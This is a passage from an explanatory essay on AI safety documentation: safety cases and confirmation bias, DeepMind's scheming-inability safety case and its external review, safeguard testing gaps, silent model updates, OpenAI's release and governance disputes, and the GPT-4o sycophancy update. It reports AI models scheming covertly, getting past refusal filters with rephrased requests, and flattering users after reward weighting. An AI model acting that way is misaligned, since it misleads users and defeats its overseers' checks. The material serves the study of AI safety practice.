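The British government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the wider causes, and published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to three design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

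BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had designed and modified the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

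BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open", or unresolved, and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct, was in both groups. The danger that proved fatal had therefore been listed, but nobody had properly assessed it.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task properly. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified, many with only a vague recommendation for further work. The omission was serious because it left the customer with a false belief about the main result of the work.

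The customer and the adviser could have done much more to protect themselves. The ministry's team did not read the company's reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The ministry's team then worked through the remaining hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, a duct in the same hot-air system ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

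In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures, and apologised.

### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave didn't think dishonesty was the whole explanation. Most people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Human Factors 101 says in *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* that the review compared the work to archaeology. Staff dug up old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, when they should have been looking for gaps in its safety.

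The Nimrod's thirty years of flying were weaker evidence of safety than they looked. Much of that record came from when the aircraft were newer, before the RAF began to fly them harder in the late 1990s. Some of it predated the permanent refuelling equipment, which dated from about 1989 and probably supplied the fuel for the fire. Crews had also reported fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to accept them as normal.

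The organisation also had financial reasons not to examine safety closely. Its logistics branch was trying to cut costs by 20% in five years, and Haddon-Cave concluded that financial targets had displaced safety as the priority.

The people who kept the Nimrod flying already believed it was safe because of its record, and the safety case gave them a formal justification for that belief. This was close to a post hoc rationalisation, though many of them were sincere, whereas officials in the census case had looked for a reason that would satisfy others. Proof that a company's executives honestly believed their model was safe would therefore not show that anyone had seriously checked.

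### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that the problem extended beyond one bad document. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) examined the general practice of certifying systems through an argument that they are safe. In Hawkins's account of her criticism, people who start from the conclusion that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports it and ignore evidence against it, a form of confirmation bias. The risk is greater when engineers write the case after finishing the system, because by then they are under pressure to show that it is safe and can no longer easily change the design. Writing the case may then become a paperwork exercise.

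At Larch, an engineer assigned to support sub-claim 3 would naturally report the 99%. If rephrased requests got through the filter more often, the engineer might honestly decide that these requests were unusual and leave them out. Someone assigned to break the filter would start with them.

Defenders of safety cases largely accept this point. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a case free of this bias. The disagreement is mainly about whether better procedures can control the bias.

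Hawkins's proposed method makes counter-arguments compulsory. After each level of the argument, the writers look for two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, such as a log of Larch's model running an attack alone. An undercutting challenge is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if Larch had trained its filter on the test requests, the filter might still work, but the 99% result would no longer be a good reason to think so. Undercutting challenges are easier to overlook because nothing has visibly gone wrong. The method's weakness is that the writers still decide which challenges to record and when they have answered them.

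Another answer is to have someone independent challenge the case. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson argued that this is why British and Australian offshore regulators emphasize rigorous challenge. He had helped to develop the British system, so he was defending his own work. He thought Leveson relied too heavily on the Nimrod, which he considered a seriously flawed example, and he found no support for her statement that accident rates were much higher in some industries that use safety cases. He also cited a 2003 review for the British regulator, which found good support for the view that safety cases had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. But he agreed with Leveson that rigorous studies are scarce. Major accidents are rare, and the effect of safety cases is hard to separate from other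 influences.

QinetiQ's failure to read the reports shows that appointing an independent adviser isn't enough. A reviewer needs time, expertise and the power to refuse approval. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator could also commission a "risk case", in which a third party argues that the AI system is dangerous.

Haddon-Cave recommended calling the military's own document a "Risk Case", to remind its writers that their job was to manage risk and not to assume safety. He wanted the armed forces to write it themselves, with a major role for maintenance staff and aircrew. Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base had known that the safety case existed. Independent reviewers can still look for flaws in a case written by the people who know the system best. Despite his criticisms, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly.

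The last remedy is to write the case before the decision. The case would then contain the reasons available at the time, as the *Chenery* rule requires, and the developer could still change the design or stop the release if the result was bad. The Nimrod's engineers did not have that chance because the aircraft had already been in service for more than 30 years. Writing early helps less if managers have already promised a launch date, because the writers know what conclusion managers expect.

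These remedies can reduce the bias only if someone is willing to act on bad news. Leveson's objection is therefore strongest where the developer writes the safety case, chooses the reviewers and makes the final decision, as most AI companies do.

### Whether AI documents share the weakness

Few AI companies publish anything as explicit as a safety case, though Anthropic's risk reports come close. Buhl and colleagues noted in 2024 that system cards arguably already contained inability arguments, but developers had not set out the steps in those arguments. BAE Systems had a list of hazards on which an inspector could count the open entries, but AI companies often have no such list. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

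Google DeepMind published a structured safety case, which Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The case's main claim was that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances. DeepMind then used tests on substitute tasks to argue that the model fell short.

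Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case and set out to show that the system was unsafe. They attacked DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, which it had used to argue that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, faulty code cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes.

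The CrowdStrike example is a good one, but Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as the financial threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, so they show that a damaging change can get past ordinary controls, but not how often a deliberate saboteur would succeed.

The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in actual use. DeepMind had listed several weaknesses in its own argument, as Hawkins's method would require, but it had not estimated the remaining risks or explained why they were acceptable. Barrett and colleagues said such gaps reflected the state of the field and praised DeepMind for publishing the case at all.

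Though outsiders could examine the argument in detail, they also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research.

### Tests before and after safeguards

Readers of a system card often have to work out which argument a test supports. Tests without safeguards show what a model can do, so they bear on the inability argument, while tests with safeguards bear on the control argument. If Larch published only tests with safeguards, readers could not tell whether the model lacked dangerous knowledge or refused to share it, and the difference would matter as soon as someone got around the safeguards.

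Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, compared what companies reported. They work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

| Developer and model | What the developer reported |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI, o1 | Tests before and after safeguards |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Tests on versions that refused fewer requests, but none after safeguards |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Tests after safeguards only |
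| Alibaba, Qwen-2.5 | Basic tests after safeguards |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | A general statement that it had found no meaningful help to malicious actors |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No safety tests |

These models are now old, so the comparison shows earlier practice. OpenAI's own practice was inconsistent, since it released its Deep Research product before publishing a full account of the safety tests on the underlying model, o3.

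The researchers also ran a small demonstration. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they measured chemical knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Either test alone would have missed part of this difference. The risk thresholds were only illustrative, so the results do not show whether either model was safe to release.

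### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A safety case holds only within its scope. If Larch replaces the filter in May, its evidence from March may no longer apply. Customers use a whole system, including the model, its filters, its standing instructions and the software that routes each request. A company can change any of these without changing the product's name.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports an audit of public documents from 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. The auditors looked for a specific version named in the safety evaluation, a matching identifier that customers can see, and a clear account of when a change in behaviour leads to new tests or limits the old claims. No provider met the full standard.

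The auditors also tested some systems directly and found that behaviour could vary with the language of a request, the service hosting the model and the date, in one case over 30 days of repeated tests. They could not establish the causes because no public information linked the systems to a particular evaluated version.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) reached a similar result with nine developers and seven hosts. Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results, and all nine gave their models dated or numbered identifiers. But none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the evaluated model was the one in use. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while moving customers through several versions of the underlying model. On a 37-point scale for disclosing changes after release, OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. One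 person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence.

The findings of the two studies mean that outsiders have to take a company's word that its published evidence still applies. Neither study shows that a company tested one model and secretly sold another, and an unannounced change may make a system safer.

This matters to businesses that build on a model and must make their own safety arguments. In a trial described in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a customer called RobotCorp could make only limited use of an AI developer's safety case. The paper recommends that developers state the conditions under which their claims hold, as suppliers of railway and car components do, and identify the configuration their test results apply to. A customer could run its own tests instead, but Abraham and Bucknall found that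 six of the nine developers' terms of service restricted benchmarking or certain competitive uses in ways that might discourage this.

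## OpenAI's reasons for opening, withholding and releasing models, 2016 to 2023

The plaintiffs in the census case had thousands of pages of internal email, which critics of AI companies rarely get. OpenAI is a partial exception because Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued it. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and now owns a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he accused OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its investor Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), the trial began in April 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, California.

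The lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* made public many of the founders' emails, along with internal documents and sworn testimony. OpenAI had already published some emails in 2024. Both sides chose material that helped them.

### Openness and recruitment

OpenAI launched as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015. In its announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, to share any patents with the world and to collaborate freely with other institutions. It argued that AI should be spread widely, and that an organisation with no need to make money could focus on benefiting humanity.

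OpenAI's original promise was more guarded than the copy now on its website, which no longer includes the word "safely". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reproduced the text on the day of the announcement, when it said OpenAI wanted AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words the next day.

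In private, the founders had discussed limits on openness for months. In a June 2015 email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman expected an ongoing conversation about which work to open-source. In October, according to Field's list of trial exhibits in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, he proposed a safety board that would act as a "second key" for dangerous releases. In November he planned bylaws requiring the directors' consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

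The founders also saw the announcement as a way to hire people. Musk wrote three days before the launch that its "whole point" was "to attract top talent". OpenAI was competing for researchers with richer companies, above all Google's DeepMind. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

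An exchange on 2 January 2016 connected openness to hiring. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had emailed Musk to object to interviews in which OpenAI's founders praised open-source AI. He linked to an essay on its dangers and asked for counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the essay's argument. If AI suddenly began to improve very fast, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware build unsafe AI.

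Sutskever didn't dispute this. He wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

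The founders were willing to tell outsiders some of their reasons. In March 2016 a fact-checker at *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted an answer, which Musk approved, saying that this was the best approach in the short term but that OpenAI might later hold back a dangerous technology. The draft did not mention recruitment.

The public account therefore left out a reason given in private. The omission matters because a company can drop a hiring tactic more easily than a principle, and researchers who joined for the principle might have wanted to know about the tactic. But the emails don't show that the public argument was a pretext. Altman privately told Musk in June 2015 that the safest future seemed to be one in which many people had access to AI, which is close to what OpenAI said in public.

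After Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) published Sutskever's email and used it to argue that Musk had understood that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence). In the main text of the post, OpenAI ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment, though UPI (2024) quoted the whole sentence from the emails that OpenAI shared. OpenAI also removed Hassabis's name, which became public through a trial document reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). OpenAI's argument works well against Musk, who had agreed in writing, but less well against people who had read only the announcement.

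### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI took its first prominent step in the plan to become less open. It had trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications". It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam or abusive posts. It published a much smaller version and a technical paper, but withheld the training data and training code.

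OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It also quoted its 2018 charter, in which it had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. With the charter, OpenAI had made public the change that Sutskever described to Musk in 2016.

In May 2019, OpenAI released a version with 345 million parameters and gave selected partners access to the larger ones. Solaiman (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explained that releasing a model in stages left time to study the risks and benefits between releases. OpenAI released the May version partly because it judged the marginal risk to be low, as many groups could already train a model of similar ability. It also considered how easily people could produce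 convincing text with each model size, how they were using the smaller model, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It released the full model in November.

Some critics accused OpenAI of trying to generate hype, a charge that a former OpenAI intern discussed in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). The digital rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld GPT-2, but thought the company had handled the release poorly and warned against hinting at dangers without evidence.

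OpenAI must have expected attention, and it ended the announcement by inviting readers to apply for jobs. But a frightening announcement attracts attention whether or not the company believes it. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and explained its reasons, as it had said it would. That fits the stated reason, though OpenAI may also have wanted publicity. Internal messages from early 2019 might settle the matter, but the founders' emails from the lawsuit are mainly about hiring, money and control.

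### Competition and secrecy in the GPT-4 report

By March 2023 OpenAI was selling access to its models and had raised billions of dollars, mostly from Microsoft. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it withheld GPT-4's size and design, its hardware and computing power, and its training data and method. Its stated reasons were "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

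OpenAI did not rank the two reasons in the report, but Sutskever, by then chief scientist, did so in interviews the same week. He told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, that competition was the main reason and that safety would become important as models grew more capable. He made the same point to Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, calling safety "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". The omission was small, but someone who read only the report could easily have thought that safety counted equally.

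The commercial argument for secrecy also dated back to at least January 2018, when Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, told Musk that OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google on its current funding. He said that if OpenAI kept publishing, it might be helping Google "for free", because Google could easily copy any advance and use it at scale.

Sutskever's explanation for the change of policy fits less well with the older record. He told Vincent in 2023 that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its research, because AGI would be too powerful to open-source. But he had already accepted that argument in 2016 and expected OpenAI to stop sharing. He may have meant that it should have stopped sooner, but he still described the change as a lesson learned when he had planned for it all along.

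Others suspected that OpenAI feared copyright lawsuits over its training data. Sutskever replied that the data was a technology, and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason it kept the model's size secret. He didn't answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out that the data included pirated material. His silence is consistent with a legal motive, but also with ordinary caution at a time when artists and the photo agency Getty Images were suing other AI companies.

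OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 made the model harder for outsiders to judge. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI said people needed to know what was in the training data to predict where GPT-4 would fail. He compared it to a self-driving car that had never trained in snow.

OpenAI also had to explain why it was releasing GPT-4 at all. Sutskever told Kahn that the company judged its safeguards effective enough, had banned certain malicious uses and was monitoring customers for violations. Another researcher, Ryan Lowe, said OpenAI had spent about six months making the model safer and easier to use.

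An internal document suggests that OpenAI was under commercial pressure too. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a list of complaints that Murati, the chief technology officer, wrote to Altman in September 2022. According to Murati, the company's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue, and Altman's position was that "it didn't matter how we got to this number". Her complaints were about management in general and came six months before GPT-4's release. They make it likely that revenue influenced OpenAI's priorities, but they can't show that Sutskever's safety reasons played no part in the release.

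### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

The evidence on openness, GPT-2 and the secrecy around GPT-4 concerns what OpenAI told the public, but much of the trial testimony was about what Altman told OpenAI's directors and executives. OpenAI had by then created a for-profit company, which the nonprofit's board oversaw. The directors could dismiss Altman but relied on him and his staff for information.

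Several of the disputes involve the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft that was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. In a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that the companies had set up the review process in 2021. The committee had to review any model that crossed certain capability thresholds before it was first released or used in a product. Staff kept detailed records of how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. Microsoft wrote that GPT-4 was among the models reviewed.

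Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI's AGI readiness team in 2021, testified that Microsoft had made a version of GPT-4 available in India through its search engine, Bing, before the committee evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell did not think this model was a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent. OpenAI would need people to follow its safety procedures reliably once models became more powerful.

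Microsoft's public statements about the test were incomplete and, at one point, wrong. Semafor noted in February 2023 that the company had not at first disclosed testing its chatbot in India. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, summarised a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to that summary, a Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, told *The New York Times* that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4, but Microsoft later confirmed that they had. Shaw may have believed his statement when he made it.

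Microsoft's summit paper also leaves out the Indian test in its passage about the committee. The company could truthfully write that the committee had reviewed GPT-4, but readers would naturally assume the review came before any member of the public used the model.

OpenAI's responsibility is less clear. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without telling OpenAI's leaders at the time. Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses* describes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to add GPT-4 to Bing slowly.

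The directors complained that Altman did not tell them about the test. According to Madhyamam, Tasha McCauley, a director, learned of it informally after a board meeting at which he had not mentioned it. The public evidence doesn't establish when Altman found out, so he may have known by the meeting and not reported it, or Microsoft may have kept it from him too.

### What the directors say they were told

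According to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), Keach Hagey's 2025 book *The Optimist* makes a more specific allegation, that directors discovered Altman had misrepresented safety approvals for enhancements to GPT-4. According to another summary of the book, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements, but Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one.

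If Hagey's account is right, Altman's statement contradicted the committee's decision. The committee's records could confirm this and show whether Altman had reason to think the other two approvals had gone through.

The directors also complained about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, and that this did not surprise her because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) also reports testimony from Shivon Zilis, another former director, that the whole board had been extremely concerned at getting no notice. Zilis is hardly neutral, since she has children with Musk and used to be his chief of staff, but Toner's testimony supports her on this point.

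In November 2023 the directors fired Altman. They told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no examples. Outsiders could not tell whether the dispute had anything to do with the release of a model, so they speculated. Altman returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

In December 2023, Toner said that Altman's firing was about trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). In 2024, she accused him of withholding information, misrepresenting events and sometimes "outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024). The two explanations are compatible, because a director may consider the current models fairly safe and still need accurate reports about safety reviews. McCauley testified that the directors had little confidence that the information they received allowed them to make informed decisions.

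The committee's approval was not strong evidence of safety. Toner compared building AI models to alchemy, because there was no clear way to test whether they were safe, and described the committee's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Even an imperfect review can find problems, but it doesn't help directors who don't know whether it took place.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

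Murati described a similar problem among the executives, testifying in a video deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had exempted a new model from the joint committee's review. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "No", according to AI Directory. She had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, and his account did not match Altman's. She then made sure that the committee reviewed the model.

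Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, took Murati's testimony to mean that Altman had lied. Murati was under oath and had been directly involved, so her testimony is strong evidence of what Altman told her. Her belief that it was false appears to rest on what Kwon said. Altman might have misunderstood legal advice or repeated it carelessly, and ruling this out would require evidence of his conversations with the lawyers.

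*Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* attributes the model's identity to *The New Yorker*, not to Murati's testimony. The magazine identified it as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a stronger claim when he asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour to give opinions on facts that Molo still had to prove. If *The New Yorker* identified the model correctly, Murati's testimony that the review went ahead contradicts Molo's main assumption.

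### OpenAI's replies and the end of the case

OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to damage a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. These claims are good reasons to be careful with the evidence Musk's lawyers selected, but they don't show whether Altman gave his colleagues accurate information.

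OpenAI could also cite a law firm's review of Altman's firing. The firm attributed the firing to a "loss of trust", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). Zilis objected at the trial that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

Murati's testimony helped both sides. It supports the claim that Altman misinformed her about the review, but she did not present this as part of a wider disregard for safety. She said her concerns about him were "completely management related" and that she had wanted him to lead clearly and stop undermining her. She had given Sutskever much of the material for a 52-page memo to the directors, but after they fired Altman she was the first to sign the staff letter threatening to leave. She testified that the directors had not followed a trustworthy process.

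Campbell testified that OpenAI became more focused on products during her time there. She left in 2024, after the company disbanded her team. But under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that the company probably needed a lot of money to build AGI, and said that in her "speculative opinion" its approach to safety was better than xAI's.

Campbell qualified her admission about money. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said that OpenAI's commercial products required large amounts of computing power, but that this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The comparison with xAI weakened Musk's claim to be the defender of safety, but it was irrelevant to whether Microsoft had used GPT-4 in India before the review.

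Musk lost the case in 2026 because he had sued after the limitation period had ended, so the court did not decide what Altman knew about the Indian test, how many enhancements he said the committee had approved, or whether he lied to Murati. A verdict on the merits might not have settled these points either. Musk's claims included breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment, and a jury could have decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission without deciding what Altman said about any one model.

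## OpenAI's GPT-4o launch and the sycophancy update

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, six months after its directors fired Altman. It became the default model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI kept updating it under the same name. Two decisions about the model are unusually well documented. Staff described the original launch to reporters, and in spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update within days of releasing it and published an account of what had gone wrong.

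### The public account of the 2024 launch

In its announcement, OpenAI said it had tested GPT-4o under its Preparedness Framework, a set of safety guidelines it had published in draft the previous December. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI reported that no category scored above "medium" and that more than 70 outside experts had looked for problems. It did not publish the individual ratings or describe the tests.

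OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August, 87 days after the model's launch. The company rated the model low risk in every category except persuasion, where its text "marginally" reached medium. Researchers measured how far GPT-4o's articles and chatbots changed people's opinions on political topics, compared with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive overall but did better in three of twelve comparisons. The highest rating in any category became the overall rating, so GPT-4o counted as medium risk. OpenAI's rules would have stopped the launch only if the model had still rated "high" after safeguards.

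The ratings in the card matched the claim OpenAI had made in May, but some of the other work it described came after the launch. The outside experts, by then more than 100, kept testing until late June. The evaluators METR and Apollo Research began working with OpenAI on GPT-4o after the text version was already public. OpenAI disclosed these dates, and it had a good reason for the later testing, since most of the card was about voice features it had held back. OpenAI wrote that it had run evaluations for the framework's four categories throughout development, "including a final sweep before model launch", but it did not say how long the sweep took.

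### One week of tests

*The Washington Post* had already reported in July that some of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a date set by the company's leaders. The article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, cited three people familiar with the matter. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. The testers then fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

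A representative of the team responsible for the tests, who also spoke anonymously, defended them. He said a week had been enough to complete the work, but the timing was "squeezed" and the team agreed afterwards, "Let's not do it again." In April he had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the final version produced alarming results, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests, booked human evaluators in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have limited time.

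OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

These accounts differ more in tone than in substance. Both sides said the testing was done in one week, and nobody quoted in the article accused OpenAI of misreporting a result. Even the critics had expected the model to pass. The public account therefore differed from the internal one by leaving out how little time the testers and advisers had. Readers in May might have trusted the ratings less if they had known this.

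Under the fallback plan, bad test results could have made OpenAI release a different version of GPT-4o, but according to the representative, some version would have launched anyway, so the results can't explain why OpenAI launched when it did. The plan also makes the party look less reckless, since OpenAI expected to have something to celebrate whatever the tests found. But the plan would have protected the public only if the advisers had enough time to spot an alarming result.

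METR later found no significant increase in GPT-4o's ability to carry out long tasks on its own, compared with GPT-4. This finding supports OpenAI's low rating for autonomy, but it came too late to influence the decision in May.

More time for these tests might not have prevented the harms that people later blamed on GPT-4o, because no category in the framework covered emotional dependence. OpenAI discussed it briefly in the system card, after seeing testers say things like "This is our last day together" to the model. The company said it intended to study the subject further, but did not rate the risk.

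### The update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) quotes Altman's post on X saying that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained immediately. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

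OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", but it did not discuss why it had approved the update. Three days later it published a much fuller post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The post-mortem begins with how the model learned to flatter users. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, and training makes it more likely to write answers like those that score well. The scores come from several reward signals, which measure qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like an answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

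An invented example shows why the weight of each signal matters. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give them 5 and 9. The honest answer wins 7.7 to 6.3 if the main signal counts for 90% of the total, but loses 6.5 to 7.5 if the two signals count equally. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked useful alone had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

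OpenAI then put the update through its usual checks. The offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions, generally looked good. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to some users and comparing their reactions with other users', and people seemed to like it. Experienced staff chatted with the model, a step OpenAI called "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its public guide to how models should behave, discouraged it.

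OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks. But those results didn't really contradict the testers. Users in the A/B test would have liked either a more helpful model or a more flattering one, so OpenAI couldn't tell from the good result which it had built. The testers' unease was a reason to find out before launching.

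OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test results were good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to explain the known limitations of each update.

OpenAI also admitted to poor communication, saying it "didn't proactively announce" the change because it expected it to be "fairly subtle". But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced the update on X the day it launched. OpenAI may have meant that it made no formal announcement. Even so, Altman had said the personality was better without mentioning that some of the people who checked it had doubts.

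### What employees added

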